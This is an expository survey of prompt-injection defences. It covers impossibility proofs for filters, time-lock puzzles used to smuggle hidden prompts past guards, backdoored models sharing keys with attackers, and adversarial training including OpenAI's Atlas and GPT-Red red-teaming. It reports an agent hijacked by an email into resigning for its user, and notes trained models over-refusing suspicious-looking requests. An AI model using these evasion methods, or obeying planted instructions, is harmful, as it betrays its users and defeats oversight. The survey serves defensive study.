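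Scrambling works for a list of addresses because their meaning doesn't matter. A filter for injections has to judge what an email would make the assistant do, which it can't do from scrambled text. Even a resilient filter makes mistakes at the rate ε. If guesses succeed independently with probability ε, the chance of at least one success in *q* guesses is 1 − (1 − ε)^*q*. If ε is one in a million, an attacker who makes a million guesses has a 63% chance of at least one success. One missed email may be enough for the attacker to steal an account, whereas a hash-table attack needs thousands of collisions to do any damage.

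### What the impossibility proofs do not give an attacker

The pessimistic conclusion also depends on attackers being able to find a failing input, and a proof that one exists may not help them find it. Vassilev concludes that some prompts will evade any policy, but adds that the proof does not show how to construct one.

Gurevich describes a game in which a Challenger picks instances of a problem and a Solver tries to solve them. In one example, the Solver needs 4^*i* steps for a string of digits that begins with exactly *i* zeros. A Challenger who draws strings of zeros and ones at random needs about a million draws to get one that starts with 20 zeros, so such strings are a minor nuisance. But a Challenger who knows that leading zeros slow the Solver down can write 20 of them on the first try.

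Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, imagines a world called Heuristica, where hard NP problems exist but are hard to find. A teacher there might need a week to find a problem that the best pupil cannot solve in a day, and a year to find one that the pupil cannot solve in a month. Impagliazzo supposes that problems in real life would not be selected so laboriously for their difficulty, but an attacker might select inputs this way. Even in Heuristica, the teacher can stump the pupil by spending more time than the pupil does. An email filter has perhaps a second to judge a message that a stranger can spend weeks writing. As Impagliazzo says of security, we should assume that people who want to break a system will spend far more on it than its legitimate users.

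The proofs by Turing and Cohen show how to construct a program that a given detector misjudges, but that program need not be a successful attack. If a filter blocks every doubtful email, the emails it misjudges are harmless messages from colleagues, and blocking those does not help the attacker.

A developer can also get around undecidability directly if the model has no tools. Glukhov and colleagues note that when instructions amount to a program, their outcome can be determined only by running the model. The developer can therefore give a copy of the model the same conversation and look at its output before anyone acts on it. This test run always ends, because the model computes each token in a bounded number of steps and the application can limit the number of tokens. If the copy uses the same random numbers to choose its tokens, it should produce the same output as the original. Running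 both takes roughly twice the computation.

A rehearsal is less reliable when the assistant can use tools. If the copy requests a web page that the attacker controls, the attacker can serve harmless text during the rehearsal and a hostile instruction later. Glukhov and colleagues add that external memory can make a model computationally universal, in which case no rehearsal of fixed length covers everything it might do. A developer could limit the computation again by stopping the agent after a set number of steps, but then the agent could not finish long jobs. Even if a rehearsal shows that the assistant would forward the sales figures, someone still has to decide whether the user would want that.

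### Filters that refuse what they cannot check

A filter can avoid missing any attack by blocking everything it cannot prove safe, as the Linux verifier does with eBPF programs. Similarly, in 1999 Bernstein's program dnscache, which stores internet addresses, gave up on a search that passed 100 entries in one bucket and treated the address as missing. Aumasson and Bernstein note that this suits a cache, which can lose data without serious harm, but that most programs have to keep everything they receive.

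Willison compares injection filters to early web forums that deleted anything resembling an HTML tag, the code used to format web pages. This stopped attackers from planting scripts, but it also prevented users from discussing HTML. Similarly, a translation service that blocks anything resembling an injection could not translate Willison's own article about injection. Glukhov and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which a model accepts only inputs its provider has approved in advance. This keeps out unexpected inputs but makes the model much less useful.

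Language-theoretic security recommends restricting the inputs a program accepts. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argue that a program's valid inputs form a language, meaning a set of strings, and that designers should keep this language as simple as the task allows. A program with a fixed amount of memory can check whether a string is a valid date. Checking nested brackets takes more memory as the nesting gets deeper. If the language can describe any computation, deciding whether an input is valid can be as hard as the halting problem, in which case programmers cannot write a check that works for every input.

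Defending against SQL injection is a good example of this approach. Recursive queries made the full SQL language able to express any computation, so Sassaman and colleagues consider it hopeless to validate in general. But a particular website may need only a few simple forms of query. Its developers can define that subset, generate a parser for it automatically, and reject everything else.

Sassaman and colleagues also require that two programs which handle the same message interpret it in the same way. They describe digital certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity, in which an attacker had listed several names. One widely used library read only the first name, while Internet Explorer also accepted two others, both belonging to banks. An injection filter and an assistant can disagree like this too. If the assistant understands a language or an encoding that the filter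 does not, the filter can correctly judge everything it can read and still miss an attack. For complicated languages, no algorithm can determine in every case whether two programs always agree.

However, a simple format is not enough to make an email safe. "Any text of up to 200 characters" is a very simple language by these standards, and it includes "forward the password resets". Sassaman and colleagues were writing about network software, where the parser largely determines what an input can do. A general model also interprets the text that the parser accepts, so the developer gains nothing without removing free text altogether. A scheduling assistant might accept only a date, a time, and "yes" or "no" from a stranger, who could still lie about the date but could not write an instruction. An assistant that summarises email cannot work like this, because its input has to include whatever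 people write.

### Who moves first

Whether a filter looks strong in a test depends on whether the attacker or the defender has to commit first. Suppose there are only two attacks and two usable filters:

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | stopped | gets through |
| Attack B | gets through | stopped |

If the attacker commits first, the defender can always pick the filter that stops the attack. If the defender commits first and the attacker knows which filter is in place, the attack always gets through. Let *L*(*F*, *x*) be 1 if attack *x* gets past filter *F*, and 0 if it does not. The attacker wants a high value and the defender a low one, so the general rule is

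max over *x* of min over *F* of *L*(*F*, *x*) ≤ min over *F* of max over *x* of *L*(*F*, *x*)

The left side, max-min, is the result when the attacker moves first, which is 0 in the table. The right side, min-max, is the result when the defender moves first, which is 1. The defender must be limited to filters that let ordinary mail through, since otherwise the defender could win by blocking everything.

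A static test corresponds to the left side, because its attacks already exist when the developer builds the filter. Deployment is closer to the right side, because attackers can study the filter before writing their attacks. Developers update the filter in response, but a successful attack may do its damage before the update arrives.

A theorem by Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma qualifies the hope offered by Heuristica, and the order matters here too. *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case ...* proves that if satisfiability, a standard NP problem about logical formulas, is hard in the worst case, then for every fast algorithm that tries to solve it there is an efficient way to generate inputs on which that algorithm often errs. The generator is chosen after the algorithm and can depend on it. The theorem does not provide one generator that defeats every algorithm, which an attacker who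 moves first would need. Although it concerns formulas rather than emails, it gives a reason not to assume that the failures of a fixed, fast program must be hard to find.

A defender who moves first can reduce the disadvantage by keeping the choice secret. If the defender in the table tosses a coin to choose the filter and hides the result, either attack succeeds half the time. But the attacker's chance of success stays near half only if the number of attempts is strictly limited. If the defender keeps the same filter, an attacker whose first attempt fails can switch to the other attack and succeed. If the defender tosses the coin again for every email, the attacker learns nothing from a failure, but ten independent attempts still give a 99.9% chance of at least one success.

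For the filter with 20 choices, hiding the suspicion score raises the number of tests the stranger needs from 21 to an average of about 524,000. If the service also limits each account to 100 tests a day, the search takes more than 14 years on average. With 1,000 accounts, it takes five or six days. If the stranger can download the filter and run it privately, the scores are visible again and no limit applies.

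The Node.js developers relied on restrictions of this kind when they chose a hash function without full cryptographic strength. According to Cheung, attackers cannot see the hashes, network delays make timing unreliable, and servers normally limit the size and number of requests. Someone who plants an injection in a web page may also be unable to see what it does, and may learn that it worked only if the stolen data arrives. But if the target is a public product, they can first practise on a private copy or account.

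### The cost of search

The practical question about a filter is therefore how much it costs to find an input that beats it. Let *C*(*q*) be the expected cost of a search that stops at the first success or after *q* attempts, and let *v* be what a working attack is worth to the attacker. For someone who is in it for the money, the search is worthwhile if

*A*(*q*) × *v* > *C*(*q*)

for some number of attempts *q*.

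Suppose each test of the filter with 20 choices costs one cent. A blind search that continues until it succeeds costs about $5,200 on average, while a search guided by scores costs at most 21 cents. If a stolen account is worth $100, the blind search loses money on a single victim. But the same email may work on everyone who uses the filter. If it works on 100 victims, their accounts are worth $10,000, and the blind search is profitable too. A filter good enough for a small company's private assistant may therefore be inadequate for a product with millions of users, even if its error rate is the same. Attackers with political or personal motives may also spend more than the accounts are worth.

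Cryptographers can give reasons to believe that predicting the output of a strong keyed hash without the key would take an infeasible amount of work. No comparable estimate exists for how much work it takes to find a sentence that an injection filter will miss, so a developer who wants a figure has to have people or programs search for such a sentence. If they fail, that shows only that finding one takes more work than they did.

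## Proofs of limits for real, bounded filters

Nobody can estimate the work needed to beat a given filter, but cryptographers can construct a model for which hostile emails are easy to write and no fast filter can recognise them. Their proof applies to ordinary bounded programs, as long as the filter has much less time than the model. Rice's theorem, by contrast, requires messages of unlimited length and a model that can carry out any computation.

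### Time-lock puzzles

A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed a design in 1996. The sender multiplies two large primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a random number *r* and a number of steps *t*. The solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

To find it, one squares *r*, keeps the remainder after division by *n*, and repeats this with the remainder, for *t* squarings in all. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so as far as anyone knows, a thousand computers are hardly faster than one.

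The sender knows *p* and *q*, so they can replace the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). For example, if *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, then *n* = 77 and (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 60. The exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4, so the solution is 2⁴ = 16. Someone who knows only *n* has to square ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16.

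Nobody knows a practical way to factor the product of two random 300-digit primes on an ordinary computer. In a puzzle with primes of that size and a billion steps, the solver needs a billion squarings, while the sender needs only a few thousand multiplications. The sender can encrypt a message using the solution as the key.

### A model that no fast filter can protect

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used these puzzles to hide hostile prompts from filters. A filter could block messages full of strange numbers, so they hid the puzzle in the choice of words. A language model uses random bits to choose among the likely next tokens. The attacker takes a small model *G* that writes innocent prompts and replaces its random bits with a puzzle and an encrypted message. Because these also look random, the result reads like any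 other prompt from *G*, such as a request for a poem.

The target is a model *M′*, which Ball and colleagues make by adding a procedure to an ordinary model *M*. For each prompt, *M′* takes four steps:

1. It uses *G* to work out which bits would have produced the prompt.
2. It treats those bits as a puzzle and an encrypted message, and solves the puzzle with *t* squarings.
3. It decrypts the message with the solution.
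4. If the result is on a list of harmful prompts, it responds to that. Otherwise it responds to the visible prompt as *M* would.

The theorem holds for any model *M* that runs within the time allowed and any *G* whose prompts vary enough. *M′* responds to a hidden prompt almost exactly as *M* would if the attacker sent the same prompt openly. *M′* and *M* behave identically on nearly all innocent prompts. If repeated squaring is as slow as cryptographers believe, then for some fixed ε between 0 and 1, a filter whose running time grows more slowly than *t*^ε can do barely better than guess which prompts are hostile. Such a filter must either let most of the hostile prompts through or block the innocent ones too.

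The theorem does not give the value of ε. If ε were one half and the puzzle took a trillion steps, the theorem would apply to filters that take far fewer than a million steps. It doesn't cover a filter that uses a tenth as much compute as the model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the result in reporting that any safety system with fewer computational resources than the model will always have vulnerabilities. The theorem requires a much larger gap in resources, and the proof shows only that some models have this weakness.

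### How realistic the assumptions are

No developer would deliberately build an email assistant that searches every message for hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may be "contrived", but they point out that contrived weaknesses sometimes turn out to matter. In 2016 an attacker stole more than $60 million on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum through a flaw that had once seemed of only theoretical interest. The theorem shows that no general method can produce a fast, reliable filter for every model, but it leaves open whether any model on the market resists filtering in this way.

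An ordinary model would solve the puzzle and obey the result only if the prompt visibly instructed it to. A filter that couldn't solve the puzzle could still block that instruction, along with some legitimate requests. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) applied the general idea to deployed systems, where it also got hostile prompts past filters weaker than the models they protected.

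The hidden message is also very short. Its length grows only with the logarithm of the security parameter, which sets the size of the primes. The message is long enough to select an item from the list that *M′* already holds, but not to spell out new instructions.

The innocent prompts must be varied enough to hide the puzzle. Email in general is varied enough, but the inputs to a scheduling assistant that accepts only a date and "yes" or "no" are not. Even a one-line email would be too short to hide the puzzle, which takes up thousands of bits at common key sizes.

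Ball and colleagues give two reasons for assuming that the filter is weaker than the model. A developer with an equally strong filter could use it in place of the model, and someone would have to make sure that the filter itself was safe. These reasons make sense if nobody trusts the model. But in prompt injection, the developer usually trusts the model not to help attackers on its own, and worries only that a stranger's text will steer it. The developer could run the same model twice, first without tools to judge an incoming email and then with tools to do the work. The theorem does not rule this out, although an email that fools one copy may well fool the other.

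The cryptographic hypothesis is that nobody can speed up repeated squaring much without knowing the factors of *n*. This is unproved, but decades of experience support it. A large quantum computer could factor *n* and solve the puzzle quickly. Newer puzzles may withstand quantum computers, but the theorem needs puzzles that look like random bits, and Ball and colleagues leave open whether it works with the newer ones.

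They also prove versions that rely on weaker assumptions and cover every polynomial-time filter (roughly, every filter whose running time doesn't grow exponentially), including filters slower than the model. In these versions, the model shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker uses. Someone must therefore have built the model to cooperate with the attacker, which is a risk for a company that downloads a model from an untrustworthy source. A stranger who emails somebody else's assistant has no such key.

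### Filters on outputs and filters that rewrite

An output filter checks the model's answer as well as the prompt. Ball and colleagues prove that in some settings even an output filter with more computing power than the model will fail. Their altered model hides a puzzle in the wording of its answers, and an answer counts as harmful if solving the puzzle reveals harmful text. The model can make the puzzle quickly, but solving it takes exponential time, so no feasible filter can distinguish these answers from harmless ones.

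In the proof, a "harmfulness oracle" solves the puzzle. The oracle represents the outside world, where a plan may do damage nobody could foresee. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. If an assistant must never send mail outside the company, a few lines of ordinary code can check the address. The theorem is more relevant to an assistant that writes long reports, whose advice a planted email might slant.

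A filter can also rewrite a prompt to destroy anything hidden in it. Ball and colleagues show that this defense fails if the attacker and the model share a secret watermark that survives the filter's edits, because the model can then misbehave whenever it detects the watermark. A watermark is more likely to survive a few changed words than a complete paraphrase. Ball and colleagues note that fully provable watermarking has not yet been achieved.

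Ball and colleagues conclude that nobody can make an AI system safe by separating its judgment from its intelligence, and that safety cannot come from filters outside the model. Greg Gluch, a coauthor, told Quanta Magazine that the team started by asking whether people could align models from outside without understanding how they work inside. The theorems support a narrower conclusion, that a filter with far less computing power than the model cannot always supervise it. The main theorem does not rule out a filter as capable as the model, which would also put judgment in a separate program.

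### The defense trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, also study filters that rewrite prompts, but their proof uses topology rather than cryptography. A wrapper *D* rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. Each prompt *x* has a score *f*(*x*) for how badly the model behaves in response, and it is safe if the score is below a threshold τ. Bhatt and colleagues prove that *D* cannot have all three of these properties:

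- continuity: similar prompts have similar rewrites
- utility preservation: *D*(*x*) = *x* for every safe prompt
- completeness: *f*(*D*(*x*)) < τ for every prompt

The theorem assumes that some prompts are safe and some have scores above τ, that the score changes continuously, and that the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece). It also requires a technical condition that ordinary spaces satisfy.

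The proof uses the fixed points of *D*, the prompts that *D* leaves unchanged. Because *D* is continuous, the set of fixed points is closed, meaning it contains every point that its members come arbitrarily close to. All safe prompts are fixed points, so any prompt with safe prompts arbitrarily close to it is also a fixed point.

The set of safe prompts is open, because a small enough change to a safe prompt leaves it safe. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed. The safe set is neither of these, so it cannot be closed. So there is a prompt *z* that isn't safe but has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. Its score is exactly τ, and *D* leaves it unchanged, so *D* is not complete.

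Suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own score, and τ = 0.5. The wrapper must leave every prompt below 0.5 unchanged, so continuity forces it to leave 0.5 unchanged too. It can still avoid failing anywhere else. If *D*(*x*) = 1 − *x* for every prompt above 0.5, then 0.6 becomes 0.4 and 1 becomes 0. If a score of exactly 0.5 counted as safe, this wrapper would have all three properties. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the result is harmless if the model's behaviour at the threshold is benign, such as a polite refusal.

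Their stronger theorems also assume limits on how fast scores and rewrites can change. Suppose that moving a prompt by some distance changes its score by at most *L* times that distance and moves its rewrite by at most *K* times that distance. Then a prompt at distance δ from *z* still scores at least τ − *LK*δ after rewriting. In the example, *L* and *K* are both 1, so the wrapper cannot lower the score of the prompt at 0.6 below 0.4. Some prompts stay above the threshold after rewriting if scores rise steeply near *z* while the wrapper moves prompts mainly in directions that hardly change the score.

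Bhatt and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They arranged prompts on a grid by how indirectly each asked for harmful content and how much authority it claimed. Of the 82 grid points with data, 66 were unsafe. They then simulated a wrapper that moved points almost sideways, at 89.5 degrees to the direction of fastest improvement. Most points stayed unsafe, including all three that the theorem predicted would. But a second simulated wrapper, which could move a point up to eight grid steps towards safety, left no point unsafe. The theorem did not predict that any point would stay unsafe under that wrapper, which was not continuous.

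### Real prompts and real filters

Real prompts are strings of tokens, with nothing halfway between one string and the next. Suppose the only possible prompts are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. The wrapper from the example turns 0.7 into 0.3 and 0.9 into 0.1, and leaves the other two unchanged. It succeeds on every prompt, because the point where it fails, 0.5, isn't one of them. Bhatt and colleagues respond that any finite set of scores can be extended to a continuous function on a connected space, and that the theorem holds for every such extension. This is correct, but the point where the wrapper fails may be one that no attacker can send.

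A filter that rejects prompts is not continuous either. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wrapper that leaves every prompt below 0.5 unchanged and maps all others to 0. It jumps at 0.5 but has the other two properties. An ordinary injection filter does much the same when it replaces a hostile email with a short notice. In practice, the hard part is determining which emails are hostile. The trilemma doesn't address this, because it allows the wrapper to depend on the true scores.

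Bhatt and colleagues also prove a discrete version, for a finite set of prompts. A wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites every unsafe prompt as a safe one must turn two different prompts into the same one. If *u* is unsafe, its rewrite *D*(*u*) is safe and stays unchanged, so *u* and *D*(*u*) both become *D*(*u*).

The model can then no longer detect whether the original prompt was an attack, so any program that records attacks has to read the prompts before the wrapper does. This is a minor drawback. Bhatt and colleagues describe this loss of information as the way the defence works, not as a failure.

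The paper lists the defences that the trilemma does not cover: training the model, changing its architecture, blocklists and classifiers, output filters, combinations of defences, adaptive thresholds and human review. Most defences in use belong to at least one of these groups.

### Attacks in pieces

A filter can also fail because it checks only one message at a time. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that a user splits into harmless-looking fragments, in a game with finitely many turns and possible messages. It assumes that some message is useful to answer after one conversation but completes an attack after another. A filter that receives only the latest message can't distinguish the two cases, so to block the attack every time, it must always refuse the harmless request too. Access to the last ten messages doesn't solve the problem in general,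 because the message that reveals the attack may have come earlier.

A filter with memory can avoid this under some further assumptions, but La Malfa and colleagues show that it may need exponentially many internal states. Those states need not take much memory, since *n* bits can represent 2^*n* states, and a full record of the conversation contains everything the filter needs to remember. Interpreting the record can be harder. If the filter can learn what is harmful only by querying a black box, it may need exponentially many queries to determine whether a message completes an attack.

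### Certifying a model in advance

A developer might try to prove once that a model is safe, instead of filtering each message. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) examines how hard it is to certify that no prompt up to a given length makes a model reveal a secret. Anyone can check a prompt that is said to cause a leak by running the model on it, but deciding that no such prompt exists is co-NP-complete. Unless NP equals co-NP, which most computer scientists doubt, some safe models have no short proof of safety that a fast program could check. Designing a defence is harder still, under the field's usual assumptions. Finding a change that prevents leaks on every prompt and preserves a list of harmless answers is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ.

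Testing a sample of prompts is a poor substitute for a proof. Feng and Stiller examined 30 cases in which a model leaked a planted secret on at least one of 4,096 prompts. On average, a random sample of 256 of those prompts would miss every leak in about 41% of the cases.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses similar results to argue against any general procedure for certifying alignment, but adds that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Feng and Stiller describe restricted models that a program can certify quickly, in which every layer but the last combines information only from short stretches of text. If two layers draw on the whole text, certification can become co-NP-complete again. A filter has an easier task because it needs to judge only the message that has arrived, and a test run may be enough for that.

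### Limits inside the model

None of these proofs rules out training the model itself to resist injection. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue that training cannot guarantee complete protection while trusted and untrusted text pass through the same layers. Their standard requires two messages with the same meaning, such as a sentence and an encoded copy of it, to produce exactly the same probabilities that the model will refuse, call a tool or write to memory.

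Part of the argument concerns how reliably anyone could tell from the model's internal states whether text is trusted. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − *TV*)

where *TV*, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of states and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap at all. A distance of 0.98 gives an error rate of 1%. At the model's input some overlap is certain, because the word "the" has the same numerical representation whoever wrote it. In later layers, where the model has combined each word with its context, Pant and colleagues assume that the states overlap. Ye and colleagues' experiments with probes suggest that they do in some current models, but whether training could separate them is the very question in dispute.

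Pant and colleagues add that finite training cannot certify correct behaviour on infinitely many encodings. This is an argument against a guarantee and does not provide a working attack. The standard is also so strict that a model fails it if rewording an email changes the probability of a tool call by a millionth, even if both versions are harmless. The argument leaves out models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, and systems in which an external program authorises tool calls.

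### The limit theorems compared

| Result | Assumes | Rules out | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amer and colleagues: undecidability | Messages of any length; a model that carries out any computation exactly | A filter of any strength that is right about every message | Filters that sometimes err or block too much; bounded messages; training the model not to run strangers' programs |
| Glukhov and colleagues: encoded outputs | A model that applies any reversible code; encoded copies count as forbidden | Output filters that forbid some texts and permit others | Input filters; training the model to refuse codes |
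| Vassilev of NIST: incompleteness | A policy that forbids infinitely many prompts | Certain proofs about the complexity of prompts | Filters of any strength; training |
| Ball and colleagues: prompt filters | A specially built model; varied innocent prompts; slow repeated squaring | Reliable filters much faster than the model | Filters about as strong as the model; training; ordinary models |
| Ball and colleagues: output filters | A specially built model and definition of harm; slow repeated squaring | Reliable polynomial-time filters, even ones stronger than the model | Harm that is easy to recognise; training |
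| Bhatt and colleagues: defense trilemma | A connected space of prompts; continuous scores | Continuous rewriting that leaves safe prompts alone and makes every output safe | Filters of any strength that block prompts; training |
| La Malfa and colleagues: fragments | A message that is harmless after one conversation and harmful after another | Useful filters that never fail but have no memory or a fixed window | Filters with the full conversation; training a model that reads all of it |
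| Feng and Stiller: certification | Bounded models and prompts; NP different from co-NP | Short, quickly checkable safety proofs for every safe model | Restricted models; test runs on single prompts; training without a certificate |
| Pant and colleagues: shared representations | Overlapping internal states for trusted and untrusted text | A guarantee from inside the model that encoding never affects its decisions | External filters as strong as the model; separate processing; training that makes attacks rare |

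## The view that models can be trained to resist

None of the proofs shows that a model has to obey instructions in a stranger's email, so a developer can let the email through and train the model to ignore them. People who favour this approach expect training to make working attacks steadily rarer and harder to find, until an assistant that reads strangers' email is about as safe as an employee who does. They don't promise that the model will be impossible to fool.

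Companies already accept that standard for their staff. Fraudsters sometimes persuade employees to pay a false invoice or hand over a password, and no company can prove that this will never happen again. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, compares prompt injection to such scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". But attacks can become unprofitable well before they all stop working, and OpenAI aims to build an agent that users can trust as they would a competent, security-conscious colleague.

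In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu compare the prompt injections that now work best to messages from a con artist. Early injections could be blunt orders on a web page, which models often followed because their training had not included such text. They write that most known attempts to make ChatGPT leak private information fail because safety training causes the model to refuse. They expect a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would, but they also want limits on what a deceived agent can do.

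The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, called the comparison with scams misleading. One clear difference is that a con artist who fools one employee still has to fool the next, while an email that works on one copy of a model will often work on the other copies, which millions of people use. Fixes spread just as fast, though, because a company can replace every copy at once.

### The training objective

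Adversarial training means training a model on attacks that someone has found against it. Aleksander Madry and colleagues wrote down the standard objective in 2017 for image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing pixels slightly. Adapted to injection, with the symbols of Liu and colleagues, it is

min over θ of E[ max over *x′* in *A*(*x*) of ℓ(*f*_θ(*s* ⊕ *x′*), *y*) ]

- θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *f*_θ is the model with those parameters.
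- *s* is the user's instruction, *x* is the data, and *y* is the behaviour the user wants, such as a summary of five emails and nothing else.
- *A*(*x*) is the set of altered data that the attacker could produce, such as the same mailbox with any fifth email.
- ℓ is the loss, which is high when the model does something other than *y*.
- E is the average over the training examples.

The inner maximum represents an attacker who picks the worst text for the current model. The outer minimum represents the developer, who looks for parameters that make this worst case harmless. The developer sets the parameters first and the attacker responds, as in deployment.

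Nobody can compute the inner maximum. With images, developers can use calculus to work out how to change each pixel to do the most damage. But the text of an email can't be changed by tiny amounts, and there are far too many possible emails to try them all. So developers have people, programs or other models search for attacks, and train on whatever the search finds. The loss on those attacks is at most the true maximum and may be far below it. Suppose attacks A, B and C succeed 40%, 30% and 5% of the time, and the search never finds B. Training on A and C might bring A down to 2% and leave C at 5%. The developer would then measure a worst case of 5%, while B might still succeed 30% of the time.

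The choice of *y* also matters. If the loss only penalized obeying the attacker, a model could reach zero loss by refusing every request, so it must also be trained to finish the user's task.

### Ranked instructions and preference training

In April 2024 OpenAI researchers led by Eric Wallace proposed the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of the sources of text in a model's input. OpenAI later added a rank for developers, so the order is now system, developer, user, tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses and *C*ᵢ the set that satisfies the instructions of the *i*-th source, starting from the top. Then

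- *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap
- *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise

The model should therefore follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with every higher-ranked one. If the developer forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model should ignore the user's request.

Taken literally, this rule does not protect the email assistant. A response can summarise five emails and also forward the password resets, so the stranger's instruction is compatible with the user's request. The 2024 version avoided this problem by training the model to ignore every instruction that arrived through a tool. That rule is much stricter, and too strict for a user who asks an assistant to deal with the requests in an email.

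StruQ, from the same year, combined training with reserved markers. A small program deletes the markers from incoming data so that an attacker can't forge them. The developers train the model to answer the user's own instruction, using both ordinary examples and examples with an extra instruction planted in the data.

SecAlign, published by Sizhe Chen and colleagues in October 2024, gives the model two answers to each poisoned example. The good answer follows the user's instruction and the bad one follows the planted instruction. Let *g* be the probability that the current model assigns to the good answer, divided by the probability it assigned before this training began, and let *b* be the same ratio for the bad answer. The loss is

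−log σ(β × (log *g* − log *b*))

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in the ratios. At the start *g* and *b* are both 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the good answer's probability and divides the bad one's by 100, the loss falls to about 0.46 for β = 0.1. StruQ only raises the probability of the right answer, whereas SecAlign also directly lowers the probability of obeying the attacker.

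In July 2025, researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley released Meta SecAlign, two Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters that they had trained this way. They added a separate role for untrusted data and published the weights, so anyone can study and attack the models.

StruQ and SecAlign both use weak searchers. Both methods insert ready-made instructions into the training data using simple rules, which covers a tiny part of *A*(*x*), and then rely on the model generalizing to attacks it wasn't trained on.

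### Attackers that learn

Researchers next used a language model to search for attacks. Reinforcement learning lets a model try different behaviours and makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. An attacker trained this way tends to repeat the first trick that works. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, noted that earlier methods usually produced either varied attacks or effective ones, but rarely both. To get both, they began by generating many different goals for the attacker in a separate step.

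Guo and colleagues trained the defender, GPT-5-Mini, by reinforcement learning but left the attacker's parameters fixed. The attacker, a model without safety training, wrote a message, tested it on the current version of the defender and revised it based on the result, repeating this until it had used all its allowed tests. The defender then trained on the final message. The tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, were simple enough for ordinary code to grade. This prevents a common failure in which a model earns its reward by fooling a model that acts as judge.

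They also paid 127 people to attack the model, usually with a bounty of $510 for each combination of model and task type. Testers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks before the training. After it, they succeeded on 11.7%, although they made more attempts per task. The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%.

After the training, scores in science and mathematics stayed level, but the model's win rate in chat against an older model fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.66, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The losses were larger when Guo and colleagues left out the harmless requests that they had disguised as forbidden ones. Robustness then rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613 because the model had partly learned to refuse anything that looked suspicious.

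In 2025, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker against Atlas, its web browser. In Atlas's agent mode, a model clicks and types on the user's behalf. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on a page or email containing the draft. The simulator returns all the agent's actions and its written reasoning. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before it submits a final attack, and training rewards it if that attack works.

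The reasoning helps an attacker because it can reveal how close a failed attack came, as the visible suspicion score did for the filter with 20 choices. OpenAI does not show this reasoning to outsiders, and it expects the reasoning to help its own attacker find weaknesses before outside attackers do.

In one attack, the attacker put an email in the user's inbox with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. Other attacks steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps.

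When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI retrains the agent, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed, and sends the new version to users. By December 2025, it had already sent a retrained version to all Atlas users. Its engineers also use the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards, and they can add techniques they see real attackers use.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker that it trained with about as much computation as it spends on reinforcement learning for one of its main models. The name refers to red-teaming, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) is the announcement, and Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, give the technical details. The main change is self-play, in which attacker and defenders train at the same time. Each round works as follows:

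1. The training program picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker, such as stealing a key, and a place where the attack will go.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender through a tool, and revises it.
3. Code and other models check that the final attack respects the limits of the scenario. An invalid attack earns nothing.
4. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
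5. GPT-Red earns a reward if it reaches its goal. The defender earns one if it ignores the attack and completes the user's task.

Both sides can lose a round. A defender that refuses to do anything stops the attack but earns no reward for the task.

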